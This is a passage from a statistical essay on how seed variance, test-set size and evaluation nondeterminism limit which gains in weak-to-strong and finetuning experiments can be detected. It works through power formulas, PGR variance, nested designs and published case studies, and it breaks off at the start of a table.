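Suppose researchers train each method r times with different seeds, and σ is the run-to-run standard deviation of accuracy. The average of r runs has a variance of σ²/r. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so

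minimum detectable gain = 2.8 · σ · √(2/r)

and the number of runs per method needed to detect a gain g is 15.7 · (σ/g)². If σ is 1 point, detecting a 1-point gain takes 16 runs per method. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use this formula for coding agents, whose scores vary between runs even without retraining. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes 36 runs per agent to detect a 1-point difference and 9 to detect a 2-point difference. At their lowest, 0.7 points, 8 runs are enough for a 1-point difference.

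The number of seeds needed depends strongly on σ, so no single number is right for every task. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, σ was about 0.1 points for text classification but 3.9 for wildlife photographs. With a σ of 3.9 points, detecting a 1-point gain would take about 240 runs per method, unless pairing removed some of the variation.

The formula also assumes that researchers know σ. When they estimate it from a handful of runs, they need a t-test, which requires a larger lead to allow for the uncertainty in the estimate. With σ at 1 point and three runs per method, the minimum detectable gain is 2.3 points under the formula but about 3.1 with a t-test.

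At the usual 5% threshold, even a correct test finds a significant difference in about one of every 20 comparisons where no real difference exists. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give an example in *How Many Random Seeds?* from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds for each side, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They recommend a stricter threshold for researchers who make many comparisons, such as 5% divided by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, this raises the minimum detectable gain by about 30%.

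Researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by pairing them, with both methods trained on the same weak labels each time, because the two scores then tend to rise and fall together. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. The weak labels vary only if researchers train a new supervisor for each repetition. If they reuse one supervisor, the differences may look very consistent, but the result applies only to that supervisor.

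*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) compared methods using paired seeds on image and news classification, with three seeds per method. Six of the comparisons involved a real change to the training, and their average gains ranged from 0.64 to 1.82 points. Du used a sign-flip test, which calculates how often an average gain at least as large as the observed one would arise if each seed's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. None of the six gains was significant, and Du presents this as a safeguard against overclaiming.

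With three seeds, however, no gain could have been significant on this test. Three differences have only eight possible combinations of signs, and two of these (all positive and all negative) are at least as extreme as any result, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/8, or 0.25. The minimum is 0.0625 with five seeds, and at least six are needed for it to fall below 0.05. Two of the six gains were significant in an unpaired t-test on the same runs.

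*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot study of about ten seeds to estimate s, the standard deviation of the paired differences. Detecting a gain of g then takes about 7.85 · (s/g)² paired runs, or 8 if s and g are both 1 point. But ten seeds give only a rough estimate of s. If that estimate is 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.7 to 1.8 points, so detecting a 1-point gain could take from 4 to 26 paired runs.

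### Items, runs and datasets together

A claim that one training method is better than another has to allow for both kinds of noise. If every run uses the same n test items, the two variances add:

SE² ≈ d/n + 2σ²/r

This somewhat overstates the noise, because seeds are also the reason for some of the disagreement between two students. With d at 8% and σ at 1 point, the minimum detectable gains in points are:

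| Runs per method | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Adding only items or only runs soon stops helping, because the other kind of noise remains. To detect a 1-point gain on a single dataset, researchers could use about 12,600 items and 32 runs per method. Each number is twice what they would need if the other kind of noise were absent.

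Spreading the runs over many datasets takes fewer runs. If the noise is independent from one dataset to the next, the variance of the average gain falls in proportion to the number of datasets. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets. With 1,000 items and a single run per method on each, and the same noise as before, such an experiment could detect an average gain of 1.0 point. It would take 44 student runs, compared with 64 for the single-dataset design, and would cover a wider range of tasks. Lang and colleagues used three datasets, which raises the smallest detectable gain to 2.7 points. Their median gain over naive finetuning was about that large, but their median lead over the best rival method was 1.0 point.

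A method may help on some datasets and not on others. This variation adds uncertainty only when a claim extends beyond the average over the datasets tested to similar datasets in general. If true gains vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points, the minimum detectable gain with 22 datasets rises from 1.0 to 1.6 points. Testing more datasets would reduce this uncertainty, but adding seeds or test items would not.

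### The variance of PGR

Each of the three scores in PGR = (s − w)/(c − w) has its own error, where s is the student's score, w the supervisor's and c the ceiling. Small errors have these effects:

- Raising s by one point raises PGR by 1/(c − w).
- Raising c by one point lowers PGR by PGR/(c − w).
- Raising w by one point lowers PGR by (1 − PGR)/(c − w).

If the errors are independent, with standard deviations σs, σc and σw, the variance is the sum of the squared effects:

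variance of PGR ≈ [σs² + PGR² · σc² + (1 − PGR)² · σw²] / (c − w)²

When PGR is near 0, error in the supervisor's score affects it about as much as error in the student's score, and error in the ceiling's score hardly matters. When PGR is near 1, error in the ceiling's score matters about as much as error in the student's, and error in the supervisor's hardly matters.

In the SciQ experiment of Lang and colleagues, the supervisor scored 83.8% and the ceiling was 93.4%, a gap of 9.6 points. One point of accuracy equals 10.4 points of PGR, so the one-point lead over the best rival is a PGR of 70.8% against 60.4%. If each of the three scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the PGR of 70.8% would have a standard deviation of 13 points. Converting to PGR multiplies the minimum detectable gain by the same factor as the lead, so with 1,000 items, d at 8% and no noise from seeds, the minimum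 is 26 points of PGR.

In practice the errors are not fully independent. The three models are scored on the same questions, and an easy set that raised all three scores equally would leave PGR unchanged. Some of the random variation in the supervisor's performance also carries over to the student. The formula is therefore more accurate for variation between separate training runs than for variation due to test items. It is also unreliable when the gap is not much larger than its own error, because the denominator could then be close to zero. Bowyer and colleagues warn that this type of approximation, the delta method, gives intervals that are too narrow on small samples.

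When two methods share a supervisor and a ceiling on one dataset, noise in the gap cannot change which ranks higher, as long as the ceiling is above the supervisor. Both PGRs have the same denominator, c − w, so a change in the gap only rescales the difference between them. If the SciQ ceiling had been 92.4% instead of 93.4%, the two PGRs would have been 79.1% and 67.4%, both higher than before but in the same order.

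A dataset with a small gap can dominate the noise in an average PGR, because each dataset's PGR is divided by its own gap. Suppose 22 datasets have equally noisy accuracies, but 21 have a gap of 20 points and one has a gap of 2 points. That one dataset contributes 83% of the variance in the average PGR that comes from the students' scores. Burns and colleagues reported the median over datasets, which limits the influence of any one of them.

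The choice of measure changes the order of methods in the results of Lang and colleagues. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, a point of accuracy is worth between 3.5 and 4.4 points of PGR, depending on the dataset. With the Qwen supervisor it is worth between 9.1 and 10.4, so an average of PGRs gives those experiments more than twice the weight. Two of the competing methods are the auxiliary confidence loss and a related loss that multiplies the weak label by the student's own prediction. These are their averages over all six settings:

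| Method | Average accuracy | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 78.53% | 31.8% |
| Product loss | 78.47% | 32.9% |

The confidence loss has higher accuracy, and the product loss has higher PGR. Both differences are too small to mean much, but a paper that reported only one of these metrics would give readers a clear ranking of the two losses.

### Exaggerated and reversed gains

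Low power also leads experiments to overstate the gains they detect. If an experiment is too small to detect the true gain reliably, only unusually lucky results reach significance. Card and colleagues describe two errors that significant results can contain, using terms from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. A Type M (magnitude) error exaggerates the size of the effect, and is measured by how many times larger than the true effect significant results are on average. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. In the example with 500 items and a true gain of 2 points, significant results overstate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the factor is 1.1.

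The same calculation applies to a new training method that is truly 1 point better than the baseline. Suppose again that d is 8%. With 1,000 items and no seed noise, an observed gain must reach 1.75 points to be significant, so every significant gain overstates the true gain by at least 75%. The table below gives the averages for this design and for four others in which σ is 1 point, assuming the researchers' significance test accounts for all the noise.

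| Design | Power | Average size of a significant difference | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, no seed noise | 20% | 2.3 points | 0.5% |
| 1,000 items, 1 run per method | 9% | 4.0 points | 6% |
| 10,000 items, 10 runs per method | 47% | 1.4 points | Under 0.1% |
| 12,600 items, 32 runs per method | 80% | 1.1 points | Under 0.1% |
| 22 datasets, each with 1,000 items and 1 run per method | 80% | 1.1 points | Under 0.1% |

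The true gain in this example is 1 point, but a reader who sees a significant 4-point gain from the design in the second row might reasonably expect a replication to find a gain of at least 2 or 3 points.

Researchers who train each method once can only test for item noise, so they get more false alarms. If two methods are equally good, σ is 1 point and the test has 1,000 items, McNemar's test on a single pair of students will give a significant result 21% to 29% of the time instead of 5%. The rate depends on how much of the disagreement between the students is due to seeds.

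Reported gains are exaggerated when researchers write up the methods that come out ahead, even if they run no significance tests, as in most of the weak-to-strong comparisons. With 1,000 items and one run per method, a method that makes no difference will beat the baseline half the time, by an average of 1.3 points when it does. That is close to trust filtering's median gain of 1.5 points over naive finetuning in question answering, so a gain of that size in a single comparison is weak evidence that a method helps.

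A study of video question answering shows how large the exaggeration can be with real data. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing which frames of a long video to show a model, first on 200 questions and then on all 900 in the benchmark's long-video set. One method's gain shrank from 6.5 to 1.7 points. Three of the four gains were larger on the smaller set, by a factor of up to 3.8, and the fourth changed sign. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full results, and the method that did worse on the full set came out ahead in 35.8% of them. The minimum detectable gain with 200 questions was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, while papers in that field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

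## How much results change when training is repeated

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on σ, the run-to-run standard deviation. Researchers can measure σ only by repeating the same training with different seeds. Weak-to-strong papers seldom do this more than a few times, so the best measurements of σ come from ordinary finetuning on correct labels. These range from 0.1 points to more than 20, and they also show that changing the seed often does not capture larger sources of variation.

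### Hundreds of runs with BERT

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, finetuned the language model BERT 2,100 times with the same settings. They varied only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the new output layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters. On three small datasets they tried every combination of 25 orders and 25 sets of initial weights. On SST, a larger dataset, they tried every combination of 15 and 15. These are the standard deviations of the validation scores, on a scale of 100:

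| Dataset | Training examples | All runs | Runs with the same initial weights | Runs with the same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Results on the small datasets vary so widely partly because some runs failed and ended up close to always guessing the most common answer.

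Fixing either the initial weights or the data order removes at most about a quarter of the variance. If each had a separate effect, the two reductions would add up to 100%. They fall far short, so most of the variation comes from particular combinations of weights and order. Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are consistently better than others, citing significant differences between the best and worst seeds on each dataset. But comparing the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would typically give a p-value of about 0.01. Five of their eight p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.03, so only the other three are good evidence that some seeds are consistently better.

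Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced the failed runs to the lower layers of the network, which almost stop learning early in training. Other researchers had blamed small datasets. When Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples, many more runs failed, but these failures nearly disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full data. They proposed restoring a correction, omitted from the usual recipe, that keeps the first steps small, and making 20 passes through the data instead of three.

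Over 25 seeds on MRPC, the new recipe reduced the standard deviation from 3.9 to 0.8 points and raised the average score from 84.0 to 90.3. The best run's score rose only from 91.2 to 91.7, so most of the 6.3-point average gain came from avoiding bad runs. A new weak-to-strong method could also beat naive finetuning by avoiding bad runs, without teaching the student anything it wouldn't learn in a good naive run. Some variation remained even without failed runs. On RTE, the standard deviation was still 2.7 points, and models that fitted the training data equally well differed noticeably on new data.

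### Why extra seeds can stop helping

A new seed changes only some of the choices behind a score. The choices that stay fixed push every run in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove their effect. Bouthillier and colleagues describe this with ρ, the average correlation between runs. If a single run has variance V, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ρ · V · (k − 1)/k

As k grows, the left-hand term shrinks towards zero and the right-hand term approaches ρ · V. If ρ is 0.5, the average of any number of runs is no more precise than the average of two independent runs.

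They measured this on their five tasks by comparing up to 100 partial repetitions with an ideal procedure that repeats everything, including the search for good settings. Changing only the initial weights, which was the usual practice, was never more informative than about two ideal repetitions. Drawing a new data sample each time was as informative as 2 to 10 ideal repetitions, depending on the task. Changing everything except the settings was as informative as 2 to 100, and 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure. This takes no longer than changing the initial weights alone, so there is little reason to hold the other choices fixed.

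Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often common ways of comparing methods give the wrong answer. They counted an improvement as real if the new method would win at least three out of four paired runs. If researchers ran each method once and accepted any lead as large as a typical published improvement, which was about 2σ on these tasks, they would accept about 10% of methods that are no better and miss about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold raised the share of missed improvements to about 90%. This is because a method that wins three out of four runs is only about 1σ better, so an accurate average will nearly always fall below 2σ. Their own test uses the share of paired runs that the new method wins, with a confidence interval. It accepted about 5% of methods that are no better and missed about 30% of real improvements.

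### Small gains under new seeds

Three papers from 2026 show what happens to gains of a few points in current models.

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model to pick the one true statement out of three about a picture. With random seed 42, its error rate on 1,000 test items fell from 4.9% with 2,000 training examples to 3.9% with 2,348 and 3.5% with 2,600. A paired analysis of the test items gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points for the first improvement, which excludes zero. When they retrained at each size with three new seeds, the average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03% and 4.07%, so the apparent benefit of more data disappeared. The interval had accounted for random variation in the choice of test items, but not for variation between training runs. Models that differed only in their seed gave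 different answers on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 items.

*A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how a small model can learn from a larger one, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. Its loss mixes forward and reverse KL, adjusting the mixture for each word or word fragment based on signals such as the larger model's uncertainty. The paper compares this method with rules that use only one signal and with a fixed mixture. On two tweet-classification tasks, with one seed per run, the full method beat the single-signal rules in 33 of 36 comparisons.

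After reviewers asked for more seeds, the team picked nine headline comparisons, including one in which the full method had scored lower, and trained both sides of each with two more seeds. The gap for each seed is the difference in percentage points between the accuracies in the paper's appendix, and positive numbers favour the full method.

| Task | Compared with | Seed 42 (original) | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
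|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Uncertainty only | 4.21 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Hate | Disagreement only | −1.78 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Hate | Fixed mixture | 3.84 | −2.05 | 2.49 |
| Emotion | Uncertainty only | 1.97 | −0.56 | 0.49 |
| Emotion | Fixed mixture | 1.41 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Offensive | Uncertainty only | 2.33 | 0.93 | −0.70 |
| Offensive | Uncertainty only (another version of the method) | 1.40 | −0.47 | 1.40 |
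| Offensive | Disagreement only | 1.40 | 1.75 | −0.35 |
| Offensive | Fixed mixture | 2.33 | 2.44 | −0.93 |
| Average | | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Wu and colleagues report that all nine gaps shrank when averaged over the three seeds, that eight still favoured the full method and that none was significant. But those averages include seed 42, which the team had used to choose the comparisons. Even if the two new seeds had shown no gap at all, each average would have had the same sign as the original gap and a third of its size. The new seeds alone are a fairer test. In the eight comparisons that the full method had won, it came out ahead in 9 of 16 new pairs of runs, about what chance would produce. The data are compatible with a true advantage of a few tenths of a point, or none.

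Reported gains for coding agents, which are models that write and repair software, are similarly small relative to the noise. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 real programming problems, using three seeds for each of 78 experimental conditions. The median standard deviation was 1.2 points, while papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 3 points. The paper describes these as evaluation runs, so the seeds may have repeated only the test, in which case variation between training runs would add to the noise.

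A single seed can be misleading. In one of their conditions, the agent was trained on 4,200 examples with three seeds and solved 39.0%, 40.6% and 45.8% of the problems. The highest of these scores beats all three scores with 7,400 examples, even though the agent did 2.2 points better on average with the larger dataset.

Shen and colleagues recommend dividing the difference between two methods by the run-to-run standard deviation and treating the result as preliminary if this ratio is below 2. That is a useful warning for papers with one run per method, but the ratio doesn't account for the number of runs. A ratio of 2 with three runs per method is not quite significant in a t-test (p is about 0.07), while a ratio of 1 with 30 runs per method is strong evidence. Their table of required seeds is also unreliable, because it lists about 15 for a 1-point effect when the formula beside it gives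 6 and 80% power would take 23 per method.

### Gains that stand clear of the noise

Many effects of training are far larger than any plausible run-to-run variation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on 20,480 worked solutions to mathematics problems, using three seeds. These are some of the scores before training and at the end, in percent:

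| Benchmark | Before | After (average of three seeds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 14.7 | 66.0 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 63.4 | 0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 54.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8 | 74.2 | 0.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 68.4 | 0.7 |
| TruthfulQA (helpfulness of answers) | 94.4 | 96.0 | 0.9 |

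The 51-point gain on AIME24 is convincing without more seeds. So is the 4.2-point gain on IFEval, which is about ten times the standard error of the trained model's average. Only the 1.6-point gain on TruthfulQA remains doubtful, with a p-value of about 0.09 if the starting score is exact. In Hoque and Hossain's experiment, finetuning also beat the best prompt by about 2 points at every training size with the new seeds, even though the differences between sizes vanished. A weak-to-strong student's lead of 20 or 30 points over its supervisor is equally unlikely to disappear with a change of seed.

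The spread can also shrink as training goes on. On MMLU-Pro, Ren and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.6 points after 20 steps but 0.2 points after 640. Training for weak-to-strong students often stops early, so a standard deviation measured at the end of a long run may understate their spread.

Small gains can also be detectable. On SST, where σ is 0.28 points, five runs per method would be enough to detect a gain of half a point. Where σ is larger, pairing runs by seed helped in some of Wu and colleagues' comparisons but not in others. For offensive tweets, the gap between the full method and the disagreement-only rule had about a third of the variance expected from unrelated runs, but in five of the nine comparisons the paired gaps varied more than gaps between unrelated runs would. Three seeds give only a crude estimate of this variance, and choosing comparisons for their large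 gaps with seed 42 made the spread look wider.

In weak-to-strong experiments, sharing the weak labels should help more than sharing a student seed, because two students with the same seed share little more than the order of their training examples. Dodge and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a given order depends heavily on what it is combined with.

### One strong model is a sample of one

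Every finetuning run in these studies starts from a pretrained model, and pretraining has a seed too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied its influence by pretraining 278 small language models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The models learned from statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Yang and Park then finetuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In each finetuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed cities from both groups.

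The 278 models finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band. After finetuning, their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 reached 30%, and 216 scored within or below the range that Yang and Park treat as a failure to generalise. Choosing models by their pretraining loss hardly helped. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the top 15, about as many as in a random selection. Accuracy on new questions of the kind used in finetuning did not reveal the difference either, as the median model scored 89%.

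To compare the effects of pretraining and finetuning seeds, they took seven of the pretrained models and finetuned each with 14 different data orders. Clearly good and clearly bad models stayed that way, and their results varied much less than results did across pretraining seeds. Only models near the borderline depended much on the finetuning seed. As with BERT, the combination of initial weights and data order mattered. Yang and Park tried the initial weights from ten runs with each of those runs' data orders, and found that a run's original score didn't predict how well its weights would do with other orders, or its order with other weights.

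The models were tiny, the task was artificial, and the test was harder than the usual weak-to-strong test, which draws its questions from the same dataset as the training data. The effect may be much smaller for large language models. But repeating finetuning with different seeds cannot reveal it in models of any size, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. If a new loss beats naive finetuning in 20 runs on one Qwen model, the result is reliable for that model, but it is only one observation about strong models in general.

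Results can also vary with the model family. Shen and colleagues report that SWE-smith, a competing method for training coding agents, scored 32.6% with a Qwen 2.5 model but 25.3% with a Qwen 3 model of the same size. They suspect that its developers had unintentionally tuned it to the older family. The Qwen 3 model was also trained on fewer examples (4,776 rather than 6,402), which may explain part of the drop.

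Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model twice, but they can use several model families, or small models that are available from several pretraining seeds, such as the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. Yang and Park used these Pythia models to check another of their results.

### Separating supervisor, split and student

In weak-to-strong experiments, results also vary with the supervisor's seed, which affects every weak label. Researchers who repeat only the student's training do not measure this variation.

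Researchers cannot rule out differences in student results by checking that supervisors trained with different seeds are equally accurate. Li and Cai prove this for a class of linear students. If there are enough dimensions both inside and outside what the student can represent, supervisors with the same squared error E can leave the student with any squared error from A to A + E, where A is the student's squared error after training on correct labels.

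How much this matters in practice is unclear. The closest measurement is Jeon and colleagues' side experiment with AlexNet, in which PGR varied little between supervisor seeds, but those seeds affected only the supervisor's final layer.

A brief search in December 2026 found no paper that measures the effects of supervisor, data split and student separately. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) combines four weak models with three strong ones on 15 language tasks. Comparing these pairs can show how results vary with the choice of models, rather than with the seed used to train a given supervisor.

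A nested design would measure all three effects. Researchers would divide the data at random in, say, five ways. For each split they would train two supervisors with different seeds, and for each supervisor two students per method, also with different seeds. Both methods would use the same labels and the same student seeds, so each of the 20 pairs of students gives one value for the gain. The calculation then works from the inside out:

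- **Student variance:** for each supervisor, take the difference between its two gains, square it and halve it. The average over the ten supervisors is the student variance.
- **Supervisor variance:** average the two gains for each supervisor. For each split, take the difference between the two supervisors' averages, square it and halve it. Average over the five splits and subtract half the student variance.
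- **Split variance:** calculate the variance of the five split averages. Subtract half the supervisor variance and a quarter of the student variance.

With P splits, Q supervisors per split and R students per supervisor, the average gain has a variance of

split variance/P + supervisor variance/(P · Q) + student variance/(P · Q · R)

Noise from a shared set of test items comes on top. The formula shows why student seeds alone are not enough: raising R reduces only the last term. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the gain has a standard deviation of 0.6 points between splits, 0.8 between supervisors and 1.0 between students. Four ways of using 20 students per method then compare as follows:

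| Splits | Supervisors in total | Students per supervisor | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.32 |

In the top row, researchers who calculated the standard error from their 20 runs would get 0.22 points, less than a quarter of the true value. A gain of 0.6 points would look significant to them, even though it is smaller than the true standard error.

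A gain measured with one supervisor is more likely to hold with another if the two methods being compared respond to a supervisor's mistakes in the same way. A poor supervisor then lowers both scores equally, and the gain stays the same. This is plausible for two similar loss functions, but less so for methods designed to resist the supervisor's errors, such as trust filtering or the auxiliary confidence loss, because their advantage should depend on which errors the supervisor makes. Finding out whether it is true of a given method requires an experiment with several supervisors.

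The design in the bottom row is best for comparing methods. It uses a new split, a new supervisor and a new student seed each time, and it adds little compute because supervisors are much smaller than students. However, it doesn't separate the sources of variation. The nested design does, but one experiment of this size gives only rough estimates. With five splits, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the split averages runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so researchers would need to pool results from several datasets.

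## How much scores change when the model does not

Testing the same trained model twice can give different scores, because the model may write different answers or the software may round its calculations differently. This evaluation noise adds to the variation between training seeds. It is close to zero when researchers read the model's answer from a probability, as in most yes-or-no tasks, but can reach several points when the model writes out its answer or another model judges the result.

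### Sampled answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding.

Suppose a model answers a given question correctly with probability x. Miller splits the variance of the score on n independent questions into two parts:

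variance = [variance of x between questions + average of x(1 − x)] / n

The left-hand part is the variance from the choice of questions, and the right-hand part is the variance from sampling answers. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, so sampling answers contributes twice as much. Averaging K answers per question divides the right-hand part by K. In this example, averaging four answers per question halves the total variance, but adding more answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

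Miller advises against using greedy decoding as a lower-compute way to remove answer noise. In the same example, on true-or-false questions answered with a single token, a greedy model always gets a question right if x is above 0.5 and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as with one random answer per question.

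Pairing does not remove answer noise either, because each student's answers are sampled independently. Wang finds that averaging out this noise in a paired comparison can reveal differences several times smaller than could be detected otherwise.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

In practice, greedy decoding does not guarantee the same answer twice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the standard software changes the order of additions depending on the batch size. Repeating a calculation with the same batch gives identical results, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the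 server, which a researcher cannot control.

The resulting errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. The model may then continue with a different token, and everything after it can differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a 2026 guide, describes a prompt, decoded greedily, whose output changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

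Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured each model's accuracy with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on the 30 problems of AIME24 and 1.0 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. A chat model of similar size, which writes much shorter answers, had standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.8 points. With 32-bit numbers, the reasoning model's standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.1 points.

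Software can also fix the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an implementation with a slowdown of about 34%. A fixed order lets other researchers reproduce a score exactly, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability, because it still settles each near-tie arbitrarily.

### Prompts, answer formats and extraction

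Changing the prompt's wording or the rule for reading off an answer tends to shift scores in one direction instead of scattering them. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, compared two versions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In the standard version, the prompt lists the options and the model chooses a letter. In the other, the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on the standard version and 60.6% on the other. But ten smaller models that the team trained averaged 25.9% on the standard version, about the level of guessing, and 37.5% on the other.

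If two methods are tested in the same format, the format cannot by itself explain a difference between them, but it can hide one. Madaan and colleagues tested ten models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.57 points on the standard version of the test and 0.22 on the other, even though both versions use the same 14,042 questions. Scores on the standard version also hardly improved during training, while scores on the other rose steadily.

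Extracting the answer is harder when the model writes at length. Some evaluation programs take the last number in the text if they find no clearly marked answer. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) rejected this rule in *Phantom Gains* after finding that it had supplied 78% of the extracted answers in one pilot run. If the model runs out of space mid-calculation, the last number is close to a random guess. A strict rule that marks such answers wrong lowers scores both before and after training, so much of its effect on the measured gain cancels out, as long as the model runs out of space equally often both times.

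### Which weak-to-strong tasks are affected

Most language tasks in weak-to-strong research, including reward modeling, are classification. The student calculates a probability for each item, and the software counts the item as correct if the right answer has the higher probability. Trust filtering's tests in mathematics and chess required the student to generate answers, and RAVEN's preference training used GPT-4o as a judge.

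| Source of noise | Classification from probabilities | Generated answers | Judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | Large on small tests | In the replies, and in the verdicts if the judge samples |
| Batching and hardware | Items near the decision threshold | Can change whole answers | Can change replies and verdicts |
| Prompt format | Shifts scores | Shifts scores | Shifts replies and verdicts |
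| Answer extraction | None | Can change scores | Can misread verdicts |

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) provides evidence that batching has a limited effect on classification. Across several models and types of hardware, rounding had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A prediction can change only if its probability is close to the classification threshold. If 20 of 1,000 items were so close that their predictions were a coin flip on each run, accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points.

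Scores on multiple-choice questions can vary between runs when the model writes its answer as text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated standard multiple-choice tests on small models and found low consistency in their answers, even though each answer was a single letter. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers obtained the answers as well as what kind of question they asked.

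Replacing accuracy with the average probability of the correct answer can reduce noise further. Madaan and colleagues compared accuracy with such continuous measures on ten benchmarks. The continuous measure tracked progress during training more steadily on seven, equally well on one and less steadily on two. In weak-to-strong comparisons, however, average probability can favour methods that change the student's confidence. For example, the auxiliary confidence loss could raise the average probability on items the student already gets right without correcting any wrong answers.

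Judged comparisons are noisier because both the replies and the verdicts can vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* lists model judges among the uses that batching affects, and the 2026 paper notes that many such systems assume greedy decoding is reproducible. Random judge errors also make real gains look smaller. If a method truly wins 60% of comparisons and the judge reverses 10% of verdicts at random, the expected measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%.

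The decoding method can also favour different models on different tests. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy decoding beat sampling on most benchmarks, but sampling had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the replies.

### Small gains in mathematical reasoning

Evaluation noise affects published gains in research on mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but most in their main results table are smaller. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the standard deviation was 4.8 points on AIME24 and 0.3 on MATH500.

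Running the same model on different computer clusters also changed its AIME24 accuracy by up to 8 points, even when averaged over several seeds. Two evaluation programs both scored one model at 26.6%, but scored another at 22.2% and 17.7%. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Two papers' AIME24 scores may therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to their training methods.

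Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds on the AIME tests. The table shows the leads of five models over R1-Distill, the model they were all trained from using reinforcement learning. The standard errors after the ± signs are calculated from the published standard deviations and cover only variation between repeated tests.

| Model | Lead on AIME24 (points) | Lead on AIME25 (points) |
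|---|---|---|
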